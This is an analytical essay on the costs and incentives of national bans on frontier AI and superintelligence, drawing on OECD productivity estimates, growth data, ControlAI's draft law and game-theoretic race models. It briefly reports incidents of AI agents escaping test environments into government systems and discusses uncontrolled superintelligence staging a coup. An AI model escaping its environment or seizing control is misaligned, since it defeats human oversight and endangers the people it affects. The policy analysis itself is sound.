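The estimated productivity gain from AI in a sector is the gain among workers who use it, multiplied by the sector's exposure to AI and the rate of adoption. The gain among workers is taken to be 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental results. Exposure is between 50% and 80% in knowledge-intensive services such as finance, and between about 10% and 30% in sectors such as farming and construction. Adoption in Britain in 2034 would be 30% if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and about 60% if it spreads as fast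 as mobile phones. A sector with 80% exposure and 60% adoption would gain roughly 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 14%, over the decade.

None of the three numbers depends on how many frontier laboratories a country has. Britain does well in these projections because finance, professional services and other highly exposed sectors make up about 23% of its economy, compared with around 15% in Germany or Japan. The exposure figures also assume only the language models of 2023, with or without extra software built on them. So on the OECD's assumptions, even a worldwide halt to frontier development would not remove most of the £400 billion.

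A British ban could still reduce the gain indirectly, by making businesses slower to adopt AI. In the OECD's scenarios, the largest national gains are 1.3 points a year with fast adoption and 1 point with medium adoption. A drop of that size would cost Britain about £100 billion a year by the tenth year, probably far more than the country earns from frontier development. However, a ban could also speed up adoption. The committee argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that this trust has been damaged by recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and got into government systems. I know of no measurement that shows which effect is larger.

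### When imports are a poor substitute

The OECD estimate assumes that businesses have access to the world's most advanced models. A country that imports them depends on foreign companies and governments to keep selling. For this reason, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* says Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions that bring it income and some influence over the values and safety of future systems. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, makes a similar case in Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, where he criticises people on the left who would leave building AI to foreign countries.

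A ban would make Britain somewhat more dependent on imported AI. The objection to relying on imports is fair, but Britain mostly relies on them already, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the advanced models. Reeves herself said that the winners would be the countries that get AI out of the laboratory and into businesses and public services.

The United States is in a different position because it already has the best systems and could not import better ones. If it banned frontier development, American users would keep their current models but wait for better ones until a foreign developer caught up, which might take six to nine months. After that, the better models would probably be Chinese, and many American companies and agencies would be unwilling or unable to buy them. Filippucci and colleagues also mention research predicting much faster growth if AI matches humans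 at every cognitive task. A country in Britain's position could hope to share in that growth by buying foreign systems, but an American ban would delay it for everyone. The loss from having worse AI to use is therefore small for most countries and potentially very large for the leader, which supports premise 2.

### What AI contributes to American growth

American estimates mostly measure the investment stage of AI, when companies spend money on building infrastructure. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), explains that with a new general-purpose technology, capabilities usually improve and costs fall first, then firms invest and adopt, and productivity rises across the economy only later.

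They vary enormously:

- Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information processing equipment and software. Economists at the St. Louis Fed attributed 39% of growth in the third quarter to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs put the contribution for the whole year at "basically zero".
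- The Federal Reserve staff estimate that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%, so this was about a third of the total.
- Knightley, writing for the bank ING, attributes 50.2% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 to technology investment, or 44% on a stricter definition.
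- Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

Imports probably explain much of the disagreement. GDP measures what a country produces, so if an American company buys $1 billion of servers from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion and GDP doesn't change. Knightley's percentages don't subtract imports. In the Federal Reserve estimate, net imports of computers and parts took 0.45 percentage points off growth. The economist Menzie Chinn finds in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers and chips subtracted. His calculation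 leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which mostly happens in the United States.

If a ban stopped purchases of foreign chips, investment and imports would fall together, so American output would fall by much less than investment. Companies would also keep making some of that investment, because they need chips to serve users as well as to train new models. The headline percentages therefore overstate what a ban on frontier development would cost.

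But growth figures understate the cost of a ban in another way, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If domestic AI spending rises from 1% of GDP to 1.5% in a year, it adds half a percentage point to growth. If a ban then ended all of that spending, the economy would lose 1.5% of GDP, three times what the spending had added to growth.

Some of this loss would be temporary. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that the AI boom is crowding out other investment. Businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers, construction other than data centres has been falling since early 2025, and computer prices, which had dropped for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. If AI companies stopped building, other companies could hire the workers and buy the equipment.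 That would take time, and a sudden ban might cause a recession first.

Share prices might matter as much as construction. Households have been spending more because their shares have gained value. Chinn calculates, in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), that if household wealth stayed flat in 2026, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. That loss is nearly as large as the growth that Federal Reserve staff attribute to AI spending. A fall of around 7% in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to cause it. A ban in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based could plausibly cause a larger fall.

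### Who pays, and whether the cost grows with the share

The developers' owners would be the first to lose revenue and investment, and they may live in other countries. If Britain stopped Google DeepMind's frontier work, much of the lost profit would have gone to American owners. Britain would lose salaries, business for local suppliers and future projects. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to put up to £200 million into a British laboratory for defences against pandemics, according to Nation.Cymru, and they might give less to a country that had banned their main goal. A country's losses grow with its share of frontier development, and they grow faster if the companies are also domestically owned.

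Workers would lose jobs and the treasury would lose tax revenue. Chinn expects spending on imported equipment to do little for the rest of the economy, though building data centres and power stations may be an exception, so many of the jobs at risk are probably in construction. These losses should rise roughly in line with the amount of AI work a country hosts. The large tax estimates, like those for growth, concern the use of AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* suggests that AI could raise up to £40 billion a year in British tax within a decade if uptake is rapid.

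When researchers leave, the country loses their work whether they continue it abroad or give it up. If a country's loss is proportional to its share *s* of frontier development, and its ban removes *s* × (1 − *ℓ*) of capacity, where *ℓ* is leakage, then its loss per unit removed is proportional to 1/(1 − *ℓ*). In the earlier example of three countries, A, with 30% leakage, gives up 1.4 units of work for every unit that stops, and C, with 80% leakage, gives up five. A country that hosts little frontier development therefore loses little in total, but it can lose a lot for each unit of work its ban stops. The departures would also weaken the government's own expertise. The committee says that the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, depends on its access to talent.

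A ban would weaken the military and intelligence capabilities of the country that passes it, and those of its allies. Leahy and Alfour point out that the war in Ukraine and the recent conflict between the US and Iran involved AI, and that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos is already superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. An ally of the leading country can get much of this advantage from the leader. When a flaw in the programming language PHP took 32 British government services offline, the National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI, whose technology had found the problem. The leading country has no one ahead of it to turn to, so the loss from a ban rises steeply for countries near the frontier of AI development.

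ControlAI's draft would limit Britain's military capabilities more directly, because its rules on precursors bind the Crown. The intelligence services could not deliberately train a system to break into networks without meaningful human control, and the Ministry of Defence could not train one to design armed drones by itself. British forces might buy such systems from an ally, but the Home Secretary could order anyone operating an AI to stop using it if its dangerous skills approach a level that threatens national security.

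Retaliation could hurt a country with a small share of AI development more than one with a large share, because the harm depends mainly on who owns the laboratories and how much the country relies on the owners' home government. There is no record of how other governments respond to such a ban, but the government whose companies lost business would have the clearest motive to retaliate. Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority and dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He might see a British ban as an attack on American companies, and Britain would have a lot to lose in a trade dispute with the US. China, by contrast, would have little reason to punish the US for giving up its lead.

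Enforcing a ban would cost the government money and take up companies' time. Under ControlAI's draft, inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to an AI system and test it without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary would have to review the required precautions and rehearse emergency plans every six months. The Associated Press reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year. That puts the British budget at about $80 million. Taxpayers could afford enforcement even at several times that sum, which would still be tiny beside the ban's other costs. The US would need more inspectors because it has far more to inspect, and it would start from a much smaller budget.

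Premise 2 is therefore generally true, but not always. The largest costs are lost investment, lost military advantage and later access to better AI, and they rise with a country's share of frontier development or its lead in it. Retaliation and leakage may do more harm to countries with a small share. A country with little frontier development could still lose a lot from a ban if it depended on an ally hostile to the ban.

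### How the cost depends on what the ban forbids

| What the law forbids | Immediate cost | What makes the cost rise |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence itself | Little lost output, perhaps lower share prices | Developers get close to building it |
| Automated AI research and dangerous skills | Slower research, weaker security and defence tools | Companies automate more of their research |
| Training above a compute threshold | Delays to new models and updates | More products need large training runs |
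| New data centres | Lost construction and less capacity to serve users | Demand for AI grows |

A ban on superintelligence could have an immediate cost, even though nobody has built it. Investors value AI companies partly for what they might build in ten years, so a credible ban could reduce the companies' value. If share prices did not move, that might mean investors thought superintelligence was far away or did not expect anyone to enforce the law.

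Limits on precursors would affect companies immediately. AI companies are now using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence of this speeding up, according to a letter from the AI Security Institute. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read part of it to MPs in November 2026, and Nation.Cymru's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes it. The exception for human approval in ControlAI's draft would let companies continue, but perhaps more slowly. If an AI finishes a round of experiments in two hours and then waits two hours for someone to approve the next, the research takes twice as long. If people approve a week of experiments at once, the research hardly slows down, but the ban also achieves little.

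The rules on dangerous skills could also substantially affect ordinary products. Section 13 of the draft requires developers to manage harmless capabilities that are likely to improve the dangerous ones. Programming is an obvious example, because a system that writes and understands code well is probably better at breaking into computers. Programming is also one of AI's most valuable uses, and Filippucci and colleagues cite studies in which AI raised coding productivity by up to 56%. The draft tries to limit the cost by requiring the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk. The Home Secretary would also have to explain to Parliament why the precautions go no further than necessary.

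A compute threshold would hold back a translation model as much as a hacking model, and the American bill's pause on fine-tuning would affect businesses that only want to adapt an existing model. A ban on new data centres would affect everyday use of AI even more. Filippucci and colleagues list data centres among the infrastructure that helps an economy benefit from AI, and a country that could not build more would have to run more of its AI abroad.

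### ControlAI's distinction

Leahy and Alfour say it is good for any country to ban superintelligence unilaterally, because a system that nobody can control might stage a coup against the country that built it. But they call a unilateral American ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament". They distinguish superintelligence from its precursors. In their view, a country that renounces superintelligence gives up nothing it could have used safely. Precursors are also useful to armies, scientists and ordinary businesses, and they write that unilaterally banning any of them would hurt America. They would restrict precursors through agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

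ControlAI's British draft, including its precursor offences, would come into force three months after becoming law, regardless of what other countries do. It therefore looks like a unilateral ban on precursors.

ControlAI could answer that Leahy and Alfour are discussing only two precursors, compute and the AI systems already in circulation. The draft only monitors compute and generally leaves existing systems on the market. It reserves criminal penalties for a research aim and a few skills with less everyday value. This answer is fairly convincing for manipulation but weak for hacking, because Leahy and Alfour's own example of a strategically valuable system is Claude Mythos, which they cite for its skill at exploiting vulnerabilities. The draft would make it a crime to deliberately train a British system to have the same skill if the system could use it unaided.

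A ban on superintelligence seems unable to work unless it also covers the steps that lead there. An American ban would therefore need the same offences, and would halt automated research at the world's leading AI companies. If a ban on data centres is disarmament, this seems to be disarmament too. Without those offences, an American ban would require the country to give up little, but it would be very difficult to enforce.

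The best reply is that Britain has much less to give up than America. Leahy and Alfour are worried about America losing its strength relative to China. Britain's only lead over China in frontier AI is through a laboratory that an American company owns, so ControlAI can consistently ask Britain to restrict precursors now and ask the US to wait for an agreement. But this reply concedes the dilemma, because Britain would give up little precisely because it hosts so little of the work. A British ban also fits awkwardly with Leahy and Alfour's wish that no country should have to take a leap of faith by acting alone.

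### Whether a narrower ban is a better bargain

Narrowing a ban reduces its cost the most, and its impact the least, when it exempts activities that have high ordinary value but contribute little to superintelligence. New data centres mostly serve ordinary users, and Leahy and Alfour argue that companies could easily work around a ban on them. If they are right, a country could have a larger impact at a lower cost by banning automated research instead.

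A ban on superintelligence alone would cost little at first, only because it would stop nothing. Its cost and impact would both come later, when a company was about to build superintelligence and had the most to gain from doing so. The government would then face the full cost just when its companies, investors and generals were lobbying hardest against the ban.

Narrow bans are also easier to avoid. A company with offices in several countries could keep its London staff on permitted work and have its Californian staff run the automated research. Britain would lose few jobs, and the research would continue. So narrowing the ban may well save a small host country money mainly because the dangerous research moves abroad. Companies would find it harder to move even that research quickly out of the US, which has most of the world's AI chips, so a narrow ban there could be more effective.

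The savings from a ban limited to automated research may not last, however. While people do most AI research, a company can obey such a law and keep most of its methods. As AI systems take over more of the work, the law would forbid more of the company's daily work, increasing both the cost and the impact of the ban.

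## Whether a leading country would lose by banning alone

The third premise of the dilemma is that a country will ban superintelligence on its own only if it would lose little by doing so. But a government might accept a large loss if it expected the ban to protect the country from something much worse. The United States and China are the hardest test of the premise because they have the most to give up.

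### When a ban is worth its cost

Suppose that a ban lowers the probability of a catastrophe by *q*, that the catastrophe would cost the country *H*, and that the ban costs it *K*. The ban pays if

*q* × *H* > *K*

As an illustration, suppose a catastrophe would be as bad for a country as losing 50 years of national income. If a ban costs a leading country 3% of one year's income, the country breaks even when *q*, the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, is 0.03/50, or 0.06 percentage points. A small host whose ban costs 0.2% of a year's income breaks even at 0.004 points.

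Besides these economic costs, the leader risks a strategic loss, because a rival might build superintelligence first and dominate the leader. If the ban creates a 30% chance of such a loss, and the loss would be as bad as losing one year's income, the expected cost rises from 3% to 33% of a year's income. To break even, the ban would then have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.66 percentage points.

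The table compares these requirements with the capacity that each ban removes, using countries A and C from the earlier three-country example.

| Ban | Risk reduction needed (points) | Capacity removed | Reduction needed per 1% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large host, economic cost only | 0.06 | 52.5% | 0.001 |
| Large host, with strategic loss | 0.66 | 52.5% | 0.013 |
| Small host | 0.004 | 1% | 0.004 |

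Nobody knows how much any of these bans would lower the risk. If the reduction is proportional to the capacity removed, a lower number in the last column means a ban costs less for the same reduction in risk. On economic costs alone, the large host does best, because its ban costs 15 times as much as the small host's but removes more than 50 times as much capacity. With the strategic loss included, its ban costs 165 times as much as the small host's, and the small host does better. The two bans would cost the same per unit of capacity removed if the chance of a strategic loss were 7.5%.

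So the dilemma depends on the strategic loss a leading country would suffer by banning alone. Without that loss, the countries whose bans would stop the most work would also have the best reason to pass a ban.

Even a required reduction of 0.66 percentage points is small for someone who thinks the race is very dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a country racing to superintelligence has a 15% chance of losing control of it. A ban would only have to remove about a twenty-third of that risk. Someone who counts a catastrophe as a loss of ten years of income would need a reduction of 3.3 points, which is still less than a quarter of the 15%.

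It is harder to tell whether a ban by the leader would lower the risk at all. Suppose the leader's superintelligence would have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the follower builds one six months later, and researchers have used the time to bring the risk down to 14%, the ban has reduced the risk by one percentage point and is worth what the leader gives up. If the follower is more reckless and its risk is 16%, the ban has made everyone less safe, and giving more weight to avoiding catastrophe makes the ban look worse.

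Delay might bring some benefit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing leaves less time to solve the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue what people want) and diverts money and staff from safety research. But a ban would also close the laboratories where much of that research happens, and some of it requires studying frontier models.

The condition also counts only the harm to the country that passes the ban. Other countries would get the same protection without giving anything up, so each government has a reason to hope that another goes first.

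### The argument that China would gain

In October 2025, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the strategic argument that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues quote him. He was replying to a new statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely. He cited an announcement by Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, of a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

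The Trump administration takes a similar view. In September 2026, Trump told technology executives that the AI race would have a winner and a loser, and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China, according to *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

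Later that month Trump told the United Nations that America would "only encourage superintelligence". The remark is weaker evidence of a plan to build it than it sounds. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* points out that Trump had just ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that he seemed unaware of the term's technical meaning.

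The argument works only if China keeps going after America stops, Chinese developers pass the point where the Americans stopped, and the resulting advantage is large. The estimated American lead of six to nine months makes it plausible that Chinese developers would pass that point. Wu's roadmap is partial evidence that China would keep going. It shows what one company, Alibaba, intended to do while American companies were racing, but if the Chinese government shared the American reasons for stopping, it might not let Alibaba finish.

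Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the argument more directly in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which concerns artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI about as capable as people. They describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. They accept that racing follows from those payoffs, but think the payoffs are wrong. They argue that racing makes several kinds of disaster more likely, that its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race too.

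If China is racing partly because America is, America would lose less strategically by banning superintelligence alone than it seems from inside the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a growing risk to the person who chose it, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results and a mathematical model of the experiment suggest that people choose unsafe development partly in response to their opponent's behaviour and out of fear of falling behind, not just because they like taking risks.

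A country that had stopped would no longer provoke that fear. But the participants were not governments, and each risked only their own payoff, whereas a developer that lost control of a superintelligence would also harm its rival.

The administration's own record on chips also weakens the argument. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

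A government that mainly feared Chinese superintelligence could have refused those licences, which would also have made an American pause safer. Congress is now considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese users use them remotely.

Some AI executives want to slow AI development without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It describes how AI models are outpacing safety measures and outlines a plan for developing AI responsibly, according to HeadTopics' *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. OpenAI has described raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

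Pacing partly addresses the strategic objection, because a leader can use some of its lead to work on safety and still remain ahead. A country that is six months ahead can take a few months of extra caution on its own, but after that it again has to choose between caution and staying ahead. A permanent ban gives up the whole lead unless the follower stops too.

### The American bill after the midterms

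The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had made little progress by the end of November 2026. The House bill, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate bill, S. 5493, to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to The Standard. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the act, which Sanders plans to do in January, TechRadar reports.

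The bill's prospects have improved since September, when Republicans controlled both chambers. In the November elections Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants a ban on superintelligence at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day.

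The party's leaders have other plans. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, lists electricity costs near data centres as a priority for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and describes bills on independent testing of advanced models and companies' liability for harm. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is pushing the ban with Sanders and Casar, but *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) says it is not yet clear whether more moderate Democrats will support it.

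Trump can also veto a ban. Before the elections he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported the ban, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could also attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Sanders thinks Trump himself might be persuadable, since Trump "changes his mind every day" (quoted by McQue).

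All this fits premise 3 but is weak evidence for it. The Los Angeles Times reports that the outgoing Congress struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules, which would not have given China a lead. Fear of the economic cost, party loyalty or ordinary gridlock could explain the bill's difficulties just as well as the strategic argument. Investors seem to take the prospect of regulation seriously. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the elections, partly because of worries that the new Congress would slow AI development.

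### A model in which pausing can pay

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to challenge the assumption that a superpower always does better by racing. Two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose whether to race or pause, and then one of them builds superintelligence. A country that builds it safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival builds it safely, the country gets 1 − *W*. If whoever builds it loses control, both countries get −*C*. The model has four main variables:

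- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead, taking into account computing power, research progress and GDP.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where it makes no difference who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, can be greater than 1, so losing control can be far worse than winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can overcome the capability gap. The authors interpret it as uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

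In the model, a pause means developing with maximum safety, which is a safety level *s* of 1. Racing has a safety level of 0.85, which gives the 15% risk. The authors chose that figure by judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers, and no survey produced it directly. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on that scale.

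If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and the laggard with probability 1 − *P*. A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by eᴮ, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. For example, with Δ and σ both at 0.1, the frontrunner has a 73% chance if the choices match. Its chance rises to 92% if it races alone and drops to 38% if it pauses alone.

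Each country pauses when *C* is high enough to make its expected payoff from pausing at least as good as its payoff from racing. The appendix derives four thresholds:

| Country | Pauses against a pausing rival if *C* is at least | Pauses against a racing rival if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | *W*(1 − e⁻ᴮ)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 | *sW*(eᴮ − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 |
| Laggard | *W*(1 − e⁻ᴮ)*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 | *sW*(eᴮ − 1)*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 |

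The frontrunner's thresholds contain its chance of losing, so they fall as its lead grows and it has less to gain from cutting corners. The laggard's thresholds rise with the gap. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these values:

| Threshold for *C* | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, rival pausing | 0.4 | Below 0 |
| Frontrunner, rival racing | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, rival pausing | 2.8 | 3.6 |
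| Laggard, rival racing | 13.4 | 16.4 |

With the smaller gap, if *C* is below 2.8, the laggard would exploit any pause and the frontrunner knows this, so both race. This outcome is called Preemption. Between 2.8 and 4.3, in the Trust outcome, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the countries will pause only if each believes the other will. Above 4.3, in Safe Harmony, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

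The larger gap produces a fourth outcome, Subversion. If *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses alone because its lead makes racing pointless, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. This is the model's clearest counterexample to premise 3.

A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a joint pause easier. At a gap of 0.1, lowering the prize, *W*, to 0.7 reduces the laggard's threshold for pausing when its rival pauses from 2.8 to about 1.7. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, instead reduces it to 1.2.

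The model and the break-even calculation are more consistent than they seem. If a catastrophe costs 50 years of income and coming second costs one year, *C* is about 50, far above every threshold in the table. If coming second would cost 20 years of income, because the winner would dominate the loser for a generation, *C* is only 2.5, and with the smaller gap both countries race. Much of the disagreement between supporters of a ban and people like Pethokoukis may be about how bad it would be to lose to China.

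### What the model leaves out

The model covers a pause, and a country that pauses can still win. The American bill's temporary halt is similar, but its ban on superintelligence is permanent, and a country that kept to it would have no chance of winning.

The same formulas give a different result for a permanent ban. If the laggard keeps racing, it builds superintelligence with a 15% risk whether or not the frontrunner races too. The ban therefore doesn't reduce the risk, and the frontrunner gives up its own chance of a safe win, which is worth *P* × *s* × *W*. With the smaller gap, that is 62% of the value of winning safely. *C* drops out of the comparison, so however terrible a catastrophe would be, a lone permanent ban benefits the frontrunner in this version only if it changes what the rival does or makes the rival's system safer.

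The model also leaves out the outcome that campaigners for a permanent ban hope for, in which nobody builds superintelligence. Someone always wins, and more uncertainty only makes the winner harder to predict.

The 15% figure sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If racing carries a 5% risk instead, the frontrunner's threshold against a pausing rival rises from 0.4 to 1.1, and the laggard's from 2.8 to 4.8, so a joint pause becomes harder when experts are less worried. But the frontrunner's threshold against a racing rival falls from 4.3 to 2.3, because the laggard now gains less speed by taking risks.

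Roussel and colleagues list several other simplifications. In their model, countries choose only once, although a real race would give them many chances to reconsider. The model has two players and two options, and leaves out the option of continuing with more safety work. Both countries agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. The race ends when one country wins, even though the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. The model also treats each nation as a single rational actor, although Roussel and colleagues mention that American elections might lead a government to make decisions that differ from the nation's long-term interest.

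They argue that *C* is rising in practice because governments and voters see more danger than they used to. The evidence about voters is fairly good. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The evidence about governments is older and weaker. It consists mostly of summits, safety institutes and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Trump has since rolled back Biden-era AI policies, so the US government may now see less danger than it did then.

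Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a prohibition. A third, Leonard Dung, is also an author of *Against racing to AGI*. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. These are reasons for more care with the paper's judgements, such as the 15% and the claim that attitudes are changing. They don't affect the algebra, and readers can check that the final thresholds follow from the payoffs.

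### An older and more pessimistic model

The paper builds on the race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, any number of teams compete. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

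If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or full safety if that is more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to 1, so it takes fewer risks when it is further ahead, much like the frontrunner in the newer model. With the same values of *μ* and *e*, the chance of disaster for two teams rises to 67%.

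Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, so losing to a rival can be as bad as a disaster, but a disaster can never be worse than losing. This corresponds to *C* = 0 with the winner's advantage equal to *e*. The newer paper's results are more hopeful mainly because it lets *C* rise well above 0. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone should find the newer assumption more reasonable, since a country that loses the race still has a population.

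In the older model, teams can choose any level of safety, so they can undercut each other a little at a time until the race is very dangerous. The newer model gives them only two options, which is closer to the choice a government faces when deciding whether to pass a ban. Companies deciding how long to test a product are closer to the older model.

### If China banned first

A Chinese ban would directly cause almost no delay, but it could greatly change American incentives. In the example with the smaller gap, an American frontrunner facing a racing China pauses only if *C* is at least 4.3. If China pauses, the threshold drops to 0.4.

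In a two-country model, a permanent Chinese ban would leave the United States with no one to race against, so it would win at whatever speed it chose. Pausing would give it a payoff of 1, while racing would give it 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is always lower. In the break-even calculation, most of the 30% chance of a strategic loss would disappear, and the risk reduction an American ban needs to break even would fall back towards 0.06 points. On Scher and colleagues' estimates, the effective American lead would also be several times longer.

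That removes the reason to hurry, but countries would still have a reason to build superintelligence. In the model, a country that pauses still builds it, only more safely. An administration that thinks the race can have only one winner might treat a Chinese ban as a victory and keep building.

Competition between American companies would also continue. If the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model are companies, and a Chinese ban cuts their number from six to five, the chance of disaster in the example without information falls only from 83% to 80%. And American officials would have to believe that China had really stopped, even though a secret Chinese project would be most valuable once America had relaxed.

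China would pause only at a higher risk of disaster than America would. As the laggard, it is unlikely to win the race, so its own caution would do less to prevent a disaster. It would be least willing to pause if it expected America to keep racing.

Banning alone could be better for China than racing if it expects America to slow down in response. With the smaller gap and *W* = 1, China's expected payoff from a mutual race is 0.23 − 0.15*C*. If it bans permanently and America then develops superintelligence safely, China gets zero, which is better than racing when *C* is above about 1.5. That is well below the 2.8 at which China would join a pause in the original game. China would be giving up a 27% chance of winning in exchange for a safer American superintelligence. This assumes that an America without rivals would eliminate the risk, which is optimistic, and that China could tolerate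 American supremacy, which it may regard as nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

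## How one country's ban could change what others do

A first ban in a small host country would cost little but directly stop little work. Its supporters reply that other governments might follow. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition to ban it everywhere. He thinks Britain is well placed to lead because it held the first AI safety summit, in 2023, and set up the first national AI safety institute.

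A ban could influence other countries in several ways, some more plausible than others for a country of Britain's size.

### Ways a ban can spread

The simplest way a ban could influence other countries is by giving them a text to copy. Superintelligence is hard to define, as the differences between the British and American bills show, so one parliament's definition could save others work. A law can spread even if the country that wrote it later repeals it. In 2022 New Zealand passed a law that would have stopped anyone born after 2008 from ever buying tobacco. The British government took up the idea in 2023, and a few months later a new government in New Zealand repealed the law before the age rule had taken effect. But a model text only helps governments that already want a ban. The US Congress, for example, already has a bill but lacks the votes to pass it.

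A ban can also signal how seriously a government takes the risk. Foreign officials might suspect, for instance, that Britain banned superintelligence because of something its AI Security Institute had found in tests.

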